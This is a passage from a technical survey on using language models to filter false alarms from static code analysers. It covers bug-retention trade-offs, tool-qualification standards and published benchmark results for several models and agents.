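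Moving a warning down is in principle much safer than discarding it, because the full set *W* survives, but for this developer the two policies have the same result. Both put the same 39 warnings first, and the developer reads the same twenty of them, so the misjudged bug goes unread either way. If that bug was fifth in the analyser's order, moving it down has hidden it from a developer who would otherwise have seen it.

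Annotation preserves the most, but it helps this developer find more bugs only if the labels change which warnings they read. If they read the first twenty warnings regardless, they find four real bugs, as before, although the labels may speed up the work. If they skip the labelled warnings and read twenty others, they find 9.7 real bugs but never look at the misjudged one, just as if the labelled warnings had been discarded.

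Even so, the adjudicator serves this developer well. Someone who reads 20 of 100 warnings had no guarantee to begin with and was leaving 16 of the 20 real bugs unread. Finding more than twice as many bugs for the same effort is worth losing one that would probably have gone unread anyway. A team that reads every warning, and judges each correctly, finds all 20 bugs without a second stage. It still does so if the system moves warnings down or annotates them, provided that the labels don't sway anyone. If the system discards warnings, the team finds 19 bugs and cannot know that one is missing.

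Commercial tools can mix these policies. Datadog's *AI-Enhanced Static Code Analysis*, the documentation for a code security scanner, describes a model that assesses each eligible warning and adds a short explanation. Users can then switch on "Filter out false positives", which hides every warning labelled a false positive. This takes a team from annotation to something close to discarding. The hidden warnings still exist, so the design could pass the previous section's output test, but someone has to turn the filter off to see them. The model doesn't assess warnings from a customer's own rules, so the filter never hides those.

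### Reproducibility and traceability

An unsound analyser can still be predictable. Two people who run it on the same code with the same settings normally get the same report, although time limits like UBITect's can make borderline cases vary. If a team repeats last year's scan and gets a different report, they know that the code, the settings or the analyser's version has changed.

With an adjudicator, the first stage still gives the same output on every run, but the final list may not. Suppose a model judges a difficult warning correctly 80% of the time, and the system queries it five times and takes the most common answer, as LLM4FPM does. If the answers are independent and never "undecided", the majority is right about 94% of the time, and two complete runs will still disagree on about one in nine such warnings. Storing each verdict under the warning's fingerprint keeps the list stable,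 but only by reusing the old decision. If the provider has since replaced the model, it may be impossible to repeat that decision under the same conditions.

Reproducible verdicts can still be wrong. A model that always gave the same answer to the same prompt could discard the same real bug on every run.

Traceability to a rule is a separate property. Every CodeQL warning names the query that produced it, such as `java/command-line-injection`. A developer who doubts a warning can read the query and, if it is faulty, correct it and run it again to see every warning that the correction affects. An auditor can learn from the list of queries which kinds of error the team looks for.

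Warnings that the adjudicator keeps retain this link, but its dismissals have no comparable one. The model generates a reason along with each verdict, but that reason may not describe what determined the verdict. Even if the reason is correct, the model may treat the next similar warning differently. Datadog lets customers write guidance for the model on each rule, for instance about their own sanitiser. A team can edit this guidance after a bad verdict, but can't work out in advance which verdicts the edit will change.

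Kästner and colleagues give an example of a traceable dismissal. Astrée warns about a line that copies a switch's position into a smaller variable, because it assumes that the position can be any integer. The real switch has only eight positions, so the developer adds a directive limiting the value to the range 0 to 7, and the warning disappears on the next run. The directive has to be checked again whenever the program changes, but it records the assumption that needs checking. An adjudicator might dismiss the same warning for the same reason but state the assumption only in its explanation, where no later analysis would use it.

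### What unsound analysers have left to lose

Most analysers in everyday use don't guarantee that *B* ⊆ *W*, so an adjudicator may seem to have little to break. The best-known statement of how common this is comes from *In Defense of Soundiness*, a 2015 manifesto by a group of researchers who knew of no realistic whole-program analysis tool that didn't deliberately make unsound choices.

The manifesto's main example is `eval`, a JavaScript function that runs a piece of text as code. A sound analyser would have to assume that the text could do anything, and would produce too many warnings to be useful. In practice, an analyser may assume that `eval` does nothing unless it can work out the text in advance. Large JavaScript programs almost always use `eval` somewhere, so the gap is substantial. The manifesto calls an analysis "soundy" if it over-approximates most of the language but deliberately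 ignores a few features that experts know about. It adds that many uses, including security analysis and general bug finding, can tolerate these omissions.

The objection is correct about the universal guarantee. A soundy analyser does not provide that proof in the first place, so the product rule is a fairer description for teams that use one. But the rule also shows that the second stage loses bugs in addition to those the analyser misses, and the fact that an analyser misses 10 bugs in 100 does not justify losing another 4.5.

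The two losses also differ in how predictable they are. The makers of a soundy analyser can list its gaps, so a team that knows its analyser ignores `eval` can search the code for it, ban it, or have someone review each use. No such list exists for the warnings that a language model wrongly discards, since its mistakes may depend on a variable's name, a comment or the amount of code in the prompt.

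Researchers can measure the effect of a listed gap. *An Experimental Evaluation of Deliberate Unsoundness in a Static Program Analyzer* did this for Clousot, an analyser for Microsoft's .NET platform, by adding checks to six open-source projects and recording whether Clousot's unsound assumptions held when the programs ran. Clousot had analysed 33% of the methods soundly. In the rest it had relied on unsound assumptions, and those assumptions failed at run time in 2% to 26% of the methods. The experiment was possible because each assumption could be written as a check. The reason a model states for dismissing a warning can sometimes be written as a check too, for example that a number is never zero, but often it is a general impression that the code looks safe.

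In practice the contrast is less sharp, because an analyser's gaps can be listed but often aren't, which is of little help to the team using it. The manifesto criticises published papers for often mentioning their unsound choices only in passing. None of the experts consulted for it could name a reliable survey of how often C and C++ programs use dangerous features.

Fully sound analysers exist for restricted kinds of program. Astrée handles C code without dynamic memory allocation or unbounded recursion, which covers a lot of control software in aircraft and cars. An adjudicator that wrongly dismisses a warning here would break the full guarantee, but it also has fewer false alarms to sort out. For example, Kästner and colleagues report analyses of large avionics programs that produced no false alarms after the analyser was tuned to the code.

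### What safety standards require of the second stage

Before a tool can replace a reviewer in aviation, DO-178C requires "tool qualification", a documented case that the tool can be trusted for that particular use. A companion standard, DO-330, sets out how to make that case. In its circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the US aviation regulator, the FAA, accepts this as one way to comply with its rules.

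Whether a tool needs qualification depends on what people do with its output. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), a paper from a user group of the standards' publishers, it does if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies the result. An adjudicator can't insert an error into an aircraft's software, but it can cause reviewers to miss one. DO-178C distinguishes two cases for tools of this kind. Criterion 3 covers a tool that only automates a check. Criterion 2 applies when a team also uses the result to justify doing less of some other verification or development work. The standard grades software from A, the most critical, to D, and tools from TQL-1, the strictest qualification level, to TQL-5. Applied to an adjudicator, the scheme would probably work out like this:

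| Use of the verdicts | Criterion | Software at levels A and B | Software at levels C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person independently checks every dismissal | none | no qualification | no qualification |
| Dismissals replace human review of the warnings | 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Dismissals also justify fewer tests for the same errors | 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |

TQL-5 is much less demanding than TQL-1, with 14 objectives against 76 by the Forum for Aeronautical Software's count. The team needs no evidence of how the tool was developed. It can treat the tool as a black box and show that the tool meets the user's requirements in the setting where it will run. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, explains that TQL-4 adds a description of everything the tool does, more detail about its architecture, and verification that it meets its own requirements.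 These would be hard to supply for a general-purpose language model.

Pothon describes the aim as assurance that tools are at least as dependable as the manual processes they replace. An adjudicator therefore wouldn't have to be sound, but someone would have to show that it discards no more real bugs than the human reviewers did, which requires knowing how many they discarded. The adjudicator would also have to stay the same, and a hosted model can change whenever its provider updates it. For tools already approved under the previous version of the standard, the FAA's circular calls for an impact analysis after any change to the tool or its operating environment.

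A sound analyser's report also could not count as formal analysis under DO-178C after a language model had discarded part of it, unless something else proved each dismissal correct. In the material that AbsInt quotes, a method counts as formal analysis only if it never asserts a false property. Astrée's unfiltered report could meet that condition, and so could fully satisfy some verification objectives by itself.

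Cars have a separate standard, ISO 26262. Clause 11 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2018) covers confidence in software tools, and the *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, explains how to apply it. A team assesses whether a tool malfunction could introduce an error or leave one undetected, and how likely another step is to catch the malfunction. The answers determine the tool confidence level (TCL). A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification, while TCL2 and TCL3 call for evidence such as a record of past use, an assessment of how the developers built the tool, or validation tests.

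One of ZVEI's worked examples is a static analyser that misses errors of the class it should detect. If no other test looks for that class, the tool is at TCL3 and needs qualification. An adjudicator that discards a real bug causes the same failure, so it would belong at the same level. It could reach TCL1 only if a later step reliably caught its mistakes. The analysis covers whole tool chains as well as single tools, and ZVEI warns that a change to the process, such as removing a redundant tool, can invalidate an earlier classification. A team that replaces manual review of warnings with a model makes such a change, even if it still uses the analyser it originally qualified.

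## How well language models judge warnings

A team that wants to replace human review with an adjudicator needs to know what share of real bugs the adjudicator will discard. In published studies, that share ranges from none to more than four in five, depending on the model, the context it receives and the warnings in the test.

### Four models on Tencent's warnings

Du and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, Qwen-3-Coder and DeepSeek-R1 on the 433 warnings from Tencent's advertising software, 105 of which were real bugs. Each model judged the warnings in three setups: a plain prompt; LLM4SA, which adds the text of related functions; and LLM4PFA, which has the model write conditions for a solver to check. In each pair below, the first figure is bug retention and the second is false-alarm removal.

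| Model | Plain prompt | LLM4SA | LLM4PFA | LLM4PFA, cost and time per warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66% / 45% | 84% / 84% | 75% / 98% | $0.020, 13 s |
| Claude Opus 4 | 83% / 26% | 72% / 89% | 88% / 94% | $0.12, 17 s |
| Qwen-3-Coder | 62% / 52% | 65% / 96% | 79% / 98% | $0.0056, 16 s |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84% / 29% | 86% / 92% | 86% / 95% | $0.0025, 58 s |

With plain prompts, the four models did little better than chance. GPT-4o kept 66% of the real bugs and discarded 45% of the false alarms. Keeping 66% of the warnings at random would keep about the same share of real bugs and discard about 34% of the false alarms. The share of bugs kept and the share of false alarms discarded add up to about 100 under random selection, and added up to between 109 and 114 for the four models.

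Changing the prompt helped some models. Asking for step-by-step reasoning mostly made them keep more warnings. With it, Claude Opus 4 kept 94% of the bugs but removed only 25% of the false alarms. Worked examples were more useful for Claude, which kept 74% of the bugs and removed 72% of the false alarms, but they did not help GPT-4o.

Adding program analysis produced the large improvement, mostly by removing more false alarms. Models sometimes kept fewer of the real bugs as a result. Claude kept 83% with a plain prompt and 72% with LLM4SA. Overall accuracy still rose from 40% to 89%, because three quarters of the warnings were false.

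LLM4PFA with GPT-4o removes about 321 of the 328 false alarms but also wrongly dismisses about 26 of the 105 real bugs. Developers would read about 86 warnings instead of 433, saving roughly 107 hours at twenty minutes per false alarm. With Claude Opus 4, the same system removes about 308 false alarms and dismisses about 13 real bugs. Developers using Claude instead of GPT-4o would therefore spend about four more hours reading warnings and find 13 more bugs, which is worthwhile for almost any team.

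The figures are too imprecise to rank models with similar results. With 105 real bugs, a measured retention of 75% is compatible with a true rate from about 66% to 83%. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 differ by only two or three bugs under LLM4PFA.

Cost is a minor concern, because running LLM4PFA on all 433 warnings costs about $52 with Claude Opus 4 and about $1 with DeepSeek-R1, though DeepSeek-R1 would take seven hours if it handled them one at a time. Du and colleagues also report that the models' explanations shorten a human check from about ten minutes to three, so a model could save time even if a person confirmed every verdict.

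Companies such as Tencent expect retention of at least 90%, which neither LLM4SA nor LLM4PFA reached with any of the four models. Du and colleagues conclude that the better systems could replace at least one of Tencent's two rounds of review, but that some human review is still needed.

The warnings that every method misjudged came from functions that were, on average, 96 lines longer and had 21 more conditional statements than functions in the dataset as a whole. Most of BkCheck's warnings involve only short pieces of code, which partly explains the good results. Warnings from an analyser that follows data across many files would be harder for the models to judge.

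### Agents on test programs and real projects

Xiong and Zhang compared a plain prompt with three agents, each running on Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek Chat and GPT-5. For the OWASP test programs, they pooled the warnings of CodeQL, Semgrep, SonarQube and Joern. At least one of these tools warned about 1,303 of the 1,325 harmless programs. Converted from the share of programs still flagged afterwards, false-alarm removal was:

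| Model | Plain prompt | Aider | OpenHands | SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77% | 85% | 85% | 94% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89% | 87% | 84% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 79% | 79% | 83% | 86% |

The agents differ in how many rounds they take and how much they cost. Aider answers in one round and costs about five cents per case with Claude. SWE-agent takes nine rounds on average and costs 15 cents, and OpenHands takes about twenty and costs 19 cents.

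Xiong and Zhang tested only the best combination, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, on real bugs in the OWASP programs. It discarded 314 of 1,411, a bug retention of 78%. It discarded at most 2.4% of the bugs involving command, SQL, LDAP or XPath injection or cross-site scripting, where the code itself shows whether untrusted data reaches a dangerous operation. But it discarded 50% of the insecure cookies, 77% of the trust boundary violations, 77% of the weak encryption and 84.5% of the weak hashing. These rates imply that the last four types account for about 289 of the 314 lost bugs.

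To judge a warning about weak hashing, a reviewer has to know which algorithms are outdated and what the program uses the result for. The agent sometimes dismissed such warnings as advice on good practice. Insecure cookies and weak encryption were also among the types where it kept the most false alarms, so a more cautious threshold wouldn't solve the problem. A team could let this agent filter SQL injection warnings but not cryptographic ones.

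DeepSeek Chat removed more false alarms on average without an agent. In 145 cases, DeepSeek alone was right and SWE-agent with DeepSeek was wrong, and in all of them the agent had called a harmless program vulnerable. Its reasons often concerned a different flaw. In 80 of the 145 cases, they mentioned stack traces, the error details that a failing program prints. The agent's effect varied widely by type of flaw. SWE-agent raised DeepSeek's false-alarm removal rate by 42 percentage points on command injection and lowered it by 81 points on insecure cookies.

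Plain DeepSeek did less well on real projects. Xiong and Zhang sampled 50 of the 3,426 warnings that CodeQL issued on Vul4J, a collection of 79 known vulnerabilities in open-source Java projects. Plain DeepSeek discarded 11 of the 19 real bugs in this sample, while the three agents running on DeepSeek each discarded between zero and two. Plain DeepSeek's high removal rate on the OWASP programs may therefore reflect a general tendency to dismiss warnings, which would not show up in a test on harmless programs alone.

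The most widely quoted result from Vul4J also comes from a system that discarded most of the real bugs. OpenHands with GPT-5 identified 93.3% of the false alarms, the highest rate in the comparison. The published percentages correspond to 28 of 30 false alarms removed and 12 of 18 real bugs discarded (two of the 50 warnings are missing from the totals). OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 discarded far fewer real bugs, 2 of 19, and removed 21 of 31 false alarms. With DeepSeek, it discarded no real bugs but removed only 12 false alarms.

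### New code and the value of each ability

Claude Sonnet 4 might have seen the Java programs, or their answers, in training. Xiong and Zhang therefore took vulnerable versions of five C and C++ projects from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for testing open-source software with unusual inputs. Developers had fixed the vulnerabilities between January and March 2026, 10 to 12 months after the model's training data ended. CodeQL's default rules produced 804 suitable warnings. Two raters labelled a random sample of 50 and judged 22 to be false alarms and 28 to be real bugs.

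SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 identified 95.5% of the false alarms, against 36.4% for a plain prompt. Xiong and Zhang then removed the agent's abilities one at a time, and also gave the plain model better prompts. In counts, the results were:

| Setup, all with Claude Sonnet 4 | False alarms removed, of 22 | Real bugs discarded, of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, complete | 21 | 1 |
| without several rounds | 9 | 1 |
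| without opening other files | 10 | 0 |
| without calculations and similar checks | 20 | 3 |
| without configuration files | 21 | 0 |
| Plain prompt | 8 | 1 |
| Plain prompt with related code | 12 | 2 |
| Plain prompt with the files the agent had opened | 8 | 1 |
| LLM4SA's instructions with the whole file | 17 | 9 |

Using LLM4SA's instructions removed more than twice as many false alarms as using the plain prompt, but it also raised the number of discarded bugs from one to nine. This setup used only LLM4SA's wording and answer format, not its method of selecting code.

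Without access to other files, the agent's accuracy fell from 96% to 44%. All the lost verdicts became "unknown", so a system that keeps undecided warnings would have lost no bugs, but people would have had to spend time reading those warnings.

The value of working in several rounds is harder to generalise. The single-round version failed to dismiss 12 false alarms about unused variables that the full agent dismissed. It was given only the lines around each variable's declaration, while the full agent searched for later uses and found them, which an ordinary text search can also do. Since at least 12 of the 22 false alarms were of this kind, the gap between 95.5% and 36.4% may be much smaller on a different mix of warnings. CodeQL's rules in this sample also cover dead code and suspicious comments, so some of the 28 "real bugs" could be accurate reports of untidy but harmless code.

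### BugLens and ZeroFalse

BugLens produced the best published result on bug retention. Li and colleagues applied it to warnings from Suture, a research analyser that tracks untrusted data through Linux device drivers. Suture had issued 251 warnings on an Android kernel, of which 24 were real bugs. BugLens with OpenAI's o3-mini kept all 24 and reduced the false alarms from 227 to 9. On a second set of 24 warnings from a CodeQL analysis, it kept the only real bug and left two false alarms. It cost about ten cents per warning on average.

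The result depends heavily on the model. Li and colleagues tried six models on the 120 warnings from the kernel's sound drivers, which contained 22 real bugs and 98 false alarms:

| Model | Plain prompt: bugs lost, false alarms left | BugLens: bugs lost, false alarms left |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 18, 7 | 0, 3 |
| o1 | 18, 6 | 3, 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3, 23 | 1, 9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5, 42 | 4, 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6, 24 | 12, 3 |
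| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1, 51 | 13, 2 |

BugLens reduced both kinds of error, or at least didn't increase either, for the four models at the top. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet missed many more bugs with BugLens than with a plain question. Li and colleagues suspect that these models grow overconfident once they find a check on the data, even when instructed to test whether it works.

o3-mini was the main model because it did best on this task, and the detailed instructions were a response to mistakes that Li and colleagues had seen in BugLens's own output. Both choices are sensible engineering, but they make the published retention of 100% a best case. A team that picked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a strong model by general benchmarks at the time, would have lost 13 bugs out of 22.

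Iranmanesh and colleagues ran ZeroFalse with ten language models, none of which is its main model. They tested it on CodeQL warnings from the OWASP programs and from seven open-source Java projects. The warnings from the seven projects form a dataset they call OpenVuln, which contains 35 false alarms and 23 real bugs.

The paper defines recall as the share of real vulnerabilities found, but its OpenVuln figures fit the share of the 35 false alarms removed. GPT-5's recall of 0.914 is 32 out of 35. Grok 4's 0.857 is 30 out of 35, and no whole number of the 23 real bugs gives that figure. On this reading, GPT-5 removed 32 false alarms and Grok 4 removed 30, and neither discarded a real bug. The small open model gpt-oss-20b removed 33 but discarded five real bugs.

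Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the best models on the OWASP programs, with an F1 score of 0.910 (F1 combines precision and recall). On the real projects its score fell to 0.372 because it removed only 8 of the 35 false alarms. It scored 0.615 with a simpler prompt that left out the value flow and the rules for each weakness. Including them raised GPT-5's score from 0.621 to 0.955.

GPT-5 discarded none of the real bugs in OpenVuln and two thirds of those in Vul4J when it ran in OpenHands, although both sets consist of CodeQL warnings on open-source Java code. The prompts differ, which may explain part of the gap, and the labels were also assigned differently. In OpenVuln, Iranmanesh and colleagues counted a warning as real if it matched a published fix. Most of the real bugs in Vul4J were labelled real because a reviewer found CodeQL's description accurate. A model that accepts a warning only when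 it finds a workable attack would do well under the first rule and badly under the second.

### Small numbers of real bugs

OpenVuln's 23 real bugs come from five published vulnerabilities, and one of these, in the Spark web framework, accounts for 11 of the bugs. A model that recognises that vulnerability gets 11 correct answers. Two other projects, Keycloak and JSPWiki, supply 29 of the 35 false alarms and no real bugs. Perfect retention on this dataset is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how well a model would do on other projects.

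Real bugs can be much rarer than in these tests. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) uses 500 reviewed false alarms and eight real bugs. With only eight real bugs, losing one more lowers retention by 12.5 percentage points.

A model that is poor at judging warnings can also score well when almost all of them are false. In *Memoir*, Guan, Hou and colleagues (2026) describe a system that gives the model summaries of past false alarms. They ran CodeQL on 120 Java projects and got 865 warnings, 95.66% of them false. With GPT-4o, the system identified every false alarm in the test set, and 97.66% of its dismissals were correct, compared with about 96% if every warning had been dismissed unread.

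The test set held 15% of the warnings, or about 130. A precision of 97.66% is consistent with 128 dismissals, of which 125 were correct and three were real bugs. If those are the true counts, the system left about two warnings for people to read and discarded more real bugs than it kept. Guan and colleagues also report that the system removed 80.0% of CodeQL's false alarms on Tencent's production code, and 94.6% of those from another analyser, XCheck. Judging these results also requires a retention rate.

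Precision among dismissals, the share of dismissed warnings that are false alarms, depends on how many of the warnings are real, even if the model dismisses real bugs and false alarms at the same rates. LLM4PFA with GPT-4o wrongly dismisses a quarter of Tencent's bugs, and these make up about 7.5% of the warnings it dismisses. If only 4.3% of the warnings were real and both rates stayed the same, bugs would make up about 1.1% of the dismissals, although the system would still lose a quarter of all the bugs.

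F1 has a similar problem in the other direction. Deshapriya and colleagues point out that an adjudicator can get a high F1 for real bugs by keeping most warnings. ZeroFalse's OWASP set has 1,449 real bugs and 525 false alarms, so a program that kept every warning would score 0.85.

### Who decided which warnings were real

Labels taken from fixes, as in OpenVuln, are easy to collect and fairly objective, but every bug that nobody has fixed yet is labelled a false alarm. A model therefore scores higher for wrongly dismissing a warning about such a bug than for correctly keeping it.

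Human labels also contain errors. While examining the warnings that BugLens had kept, Li and colleagues found that Suture's reviewers had dismissed four of the 24 real bugs. These errors also cast some doubt on BugLens's perfect score, because a bug that both the reviewers and BugLens dismissed would still count as a correctly removed false alarm.

Tencent's labels come from two rounds of review by experienced staff, and Du and colleagues found no errors when they rechecked them. However, they excluded the cases that reviewers couldn't settle. Those cases are probably harder than average, and an adjudicator in daily use would have to judge them too. For Vul4J, one reviewer labelled 48 of the 50 warnings in about 20 hours.

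### Synthetic programs and remembered answers

Test suites written for the purpose avoid most of these doubts, since their makers decide which programs contain a bug. Studies can still disagree about what counts as a false alarm. For weak randomness, Xiong and Zhang report that CodeQL flags all 275 harmless OWASP programs, whereas Iranmanesh and colleagues list no false alarms. The first study counts a program as flagged if the tool warns about anything in it, and the second probably counts only warnings of the matching type.

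Some of the false alarms in the first study may therefore be correct warnings about another flaw. Xiong and Zhang acknowledge that their scoring gives an agent no credit for noticing such flaws. The strict scoring makes sense for a developer who wants to know whether a particular warning is right, but it may understate how well the agents read code.

A more serious concern is that the suites and their answers have been public for years. Klieber, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs to Adjudicate Static-Analysis Alerts with Error Reduction Techniques*, removed the identifying details from Juliet test programs and asked OpenAI's o4-mini which test each one had been. The model could often identify the original test, and in Juliet, knowing the test is largely enough to know the answer.

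Klieber and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they flipped the verdicts. The results suggested that o4-mini reasons about the programs rather than simply reciting what it remembers, but did not rule out that it does better on Juliet than it would on unfamiliar code. They therefore base their general claims mainly on FormAI, a set of C programs written by a language model, and on their own unpublished labels. In a few cases, the model's explanation persuaded them that their label was wrong.

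With o4-mini and two open models from OpenAI, they report at least 98% bug retention and 94.8% false-alarm removal on all three test suites, using repeated runs to catch mistakes. These figures are far better than any from Tencent, but the programs are also far smaller, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

Xiong and Zhang checked whether models had memorised the OWASP programs by giving each model only a test's name and asking whether the test was vulnerable. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 51.6% of the time, GPT-5 51.0% and DeepSeek Chat 49.8%. Answering "vulnerable" every time would also score 51.6%, so the models could not identify vulnerable tests from their names alone. But the experiment doesn't rule out that the models recognised the programs from their code, as o4-mini did with the Juliet programs.

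Memorisation is less of a concern for the OSS-Fuzz warnings because the fixes are newer than the model, Claude Sonnet 4. The model may well have seen much of the surrounding code, since the projects are older, but it could not have learned from the fixes which parts were vulnerable. Retaining 27 of the 28 real bugs there is therefore the most trustworthy good result for an agent, although the sample is small and many of the warnings are simple.

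### More recent results

Most of these figures come from models released in 2024 and 2025. Stronger models have since appeared, but there is little evidence on whether they discard fewer bugs.

*VulnSAGE* (October 2026) has a language model state the facts its judgement depends on, then checks those facts with program analysis. On 187 labelled warnings, it removed 89 of 97 false alarms (92%) and kept 85 of 90 real bugs (94%).

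*VulnSAGE* also tests some verdicts without relying on labels, by generating an input that should trigger the bug and running the program on it. This reproduced 25 of the bugs the system had judged real, compared with three for LLM4SA under the same procedure. On 45,440 warnings from 200 popular C and C++ projects, it reproduced 104 bugs.

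## Keeping the number of discarded bugs low

Requiring stronger evidence for each dismissal makes an adjudicator discard fewer real bugs, but it also leaves more false alarms in the list. How much evidence to require depends on how much work each kind of mistake causes. Suppose reading a warning takes twenty minutes and a missed bug later causes forty hours of work. Discarding a warning then saves time on average only if the chance that it is real is below 1 in 120, or about 0.8%. The team should therefore still read a warning with a 5% chance of being real, even though it is very likely a false alarm.

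### Undecided as a verdict

A model that can only answer "real" or "false alarm" has to pick one even when the code needed to decide is missing. Allowing a third answer, "undecided", lets the model abstain. The warning then stays in the list, and readers can see from its label that the model hasn't confirmed the bug.

*VulnSAGE* requires the model to support its verdict with a fact about the code and to cite the program relations behind that fact, such as which object a call passes to a function. An ordinary program checks the citations, so the method doesn't rely on the model to report when it is uncertain. If any citation fails, the fact doesn't count, and the model has one more attempt to correct its citations. If it can't, the warning is left undecided unless another fact supports the verdict.

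On 27 warnings from real C projects, 23 of them real bugs, the full system discarded one real bug and left one warning undecided. Without the check on citations, it left none undecided but discarded three real bugs. In another experiment, the model started without the code that the system normally collects in advance. The undecided verdicts rose from one to five, which adds reading time, but the number of discarded bugs stayed at one.

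The benefit depends on how the system treats undecided warnings afterwards. *VulnSAGE*'s retention of 85 out of 90 bugs counts one undecided real bug as lost, so a team that reads undecided warnings would keep 86. In the scan of 45,440 warnings, the reported filtering rate of 97.7% covers every warning not judged real, including the undecided ones. *sast-triage*, a small open-source tool, has the verdicts "benign", "exploitable" and "uncertain", and a person approves each suppression. But its automatic check on a code change fails only for "exploitable", so an uncertain warning doesn't block the change, and someone has to read the report to see it.

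### Choosing a threshold on a score

A model can also score each warning, which lets the team decide how cautious to be. In *Towards Effective Complementary Security Analysis using Large Language Models*, Wagner, Müller and colleagues (2025) asked models to rate each warning from 0 (certainly false) to 10 (certainly real), with 5 for "not sure". The prompt contained three worked examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning. The system discarded every warning that scored below a threshold.

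Under one study's strict criterion, removed false alarms count only if the model discards no real weakness. The first test used 403 warnings from the analyser SpotBugs on OWASP programs, 275 of them real and 128 false. At the lowest threshold, six of 23 models met the criterion. Llama 3.1 70B removed 111 of the 128 false alarms but failed because it also discarded real weaknesses.

The three best models then judged every warning five times, and the system combined the answers. GPT-4o's results show what a higher threshold gains and costs:

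| Discard if the score is below | Bug retention | False-alarm removal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 45.7% |
| 2 | 100% | 66.1% |
| 4 | 100% | 75.9% |
| 6 | 100% | 77.9% |
| 7 | 99.3% | 78.7% |
| 8 | 96.1% | 81.9% |
| 9 | 88.4% | 85.9% |

These percentages are averages over the types of weakness. In plain counts, GPT-4o removed 80 of the 128 false alarms (62.5%) at threshold 6, Qwen 2.5 32B removed 80 at threshold 3, and Phi-4 removed 76 at threshold 2. Asking five times instead of once removed only four more false alarms with GPT-4o and seven more with Qwen.

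Discarding a warning whenever at least one of the three models dismisses it removes 102 false alarms, still without losing a real weakness. (The paper gives this as 78.9%, although 102 of 128 is 79.7%.) However, under this rule a single model's mistake is enough to lose a real bug. If each model wrongly dismissed 1% of real bugs in new code, the three together could lose up to 3%. A cautious team would discard a warning only if all three models dismiss it. Going by the published overlaps, that would remove 49 false alarms.

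The second test used 114 warnings from five analysers on Mnestix, a real software project. Of these, 49 were real weaknesses and 65 were false alarms. Phi-4 removed 22 false alarms (33.85%) without discarding a real weakness, and Phi-4 and Qwen together removed 25 (38.46%). GPT-4o removed 24 but discarded one real weakness, even with five runs and a threshold of 2. At threshold 6, its best setting on the OWASP programs, it would have discarded at least that weakness, because any score below 2 is also below 6.

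Retention reached 100% in these results partly because Wagner and colleagues chose each threshold knowing which warnings were real bugs. They acknowledge that this makes it hard to guarantee the same result on unlabelled warnings. A team would have to set the threshold on one set of warnings and count the bugs it discards on another.

### Asking more than once

Klieber and colleagues use two methods to catch mistakes. The first, the consistency check, works as follows:

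1. The model judges the same warning in several separate runs.
2. The system compares the verdicts.
3. If they agree, the system accepts the verdict. If they don't, the warning is inconsistent.

Klieber and colleagues define recall as the share of real bugs that the tool flags for repair or manual attention, so warnings with conflicting verdicts appear to go to a person. If so, any real bugs among them count as kept, but any false alarms stay in the list and lower the removal rate.

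The second method, the reasoning evaluation, also starts with several runs, but its last step is different:

1. Each run produces a verdict and the reasoning behind it.
2. The model receives the reasoning from all the runs.
3. It evaluates the arguments and chooses a final verdict.

Suppose three of five runs dismiss a null-pointer warning because the code checks the pointer first, while the other two find that the program can skip the check. A majority vote would discard the warning. The reasoning evaluation can choose the minority answer if its argument is better, and the consistency check would send the warning to a person.

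Klieber and colleagues used these methods to reach at least 98% bug retention and 94.8% false-alarm removal with o4-mini, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. They used the consistency check alone on Juliet and on SV-COMP, a set of programs from an annual competition for verification tools, and both methods together on FormAI. The Juliet result is the weakest evidence of the three because o4-mini could often identify the original tests.

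Discarding a warning only when every run dismisses it lowers the chance of losing a real bug. If a model dismisses a real bug with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, then all *k* runs dismiss it with probability *p*ᵏ. With *p* = 0.2, using three runs instead of one lowers the chance of discarding the bug from 20% to 0.8%. The same rule makes false alarms harder to remove. If the model dismisses a false alarm 95% of the time in a single run, all three runs dismiss it only 86% of the time.

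### Mistakes that every run repeats

Requiring *k* dismissals does not save a bug that the model dismisses every time, because its probability of dismissal, *p*, is 1 and so is *p*ᵏ. Suppose a program has 100 real bugs. The model dismisses five of them in every run and each of the other 95 with a probability of 5% per run. One run loses 9.75 bugs on average. Requiring three dismissals reduces this to 5.01, and requiring a hundred would still lose five.

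The consistency check can't catch these five, since the verdicts agree. The reasoning evaluation is unlikely to do better if every run contains the same mistaken argument. These errors come from things that stay the same between runs, such as a missing file, a misleading comment or a wrong belief about a library function. Catching them requires more of the code, a different model, or evidence that doesn't depend on the model's judgement, such as a program that triggers the bug.

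Checking dismissals with a different model can help because models don't all make the same mistakes. For trust boundary violations, GPT-4o, Qwen and Phi-4 identified six false alarms between them, with no overlap. Such differences could also expose bugs that one model wrongly dismissed, although models with similar training data probably share some errors.

Confidence scores can fail in a similar way. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, studied selective prediction, in which a model answers only when it is confident enough and leaves the rest to a person. They trained seven code models to recognise vulnerable C functions and tested 13 measures of uncertainty and three ways of calibrating them. A score is calibrated if, for example, answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

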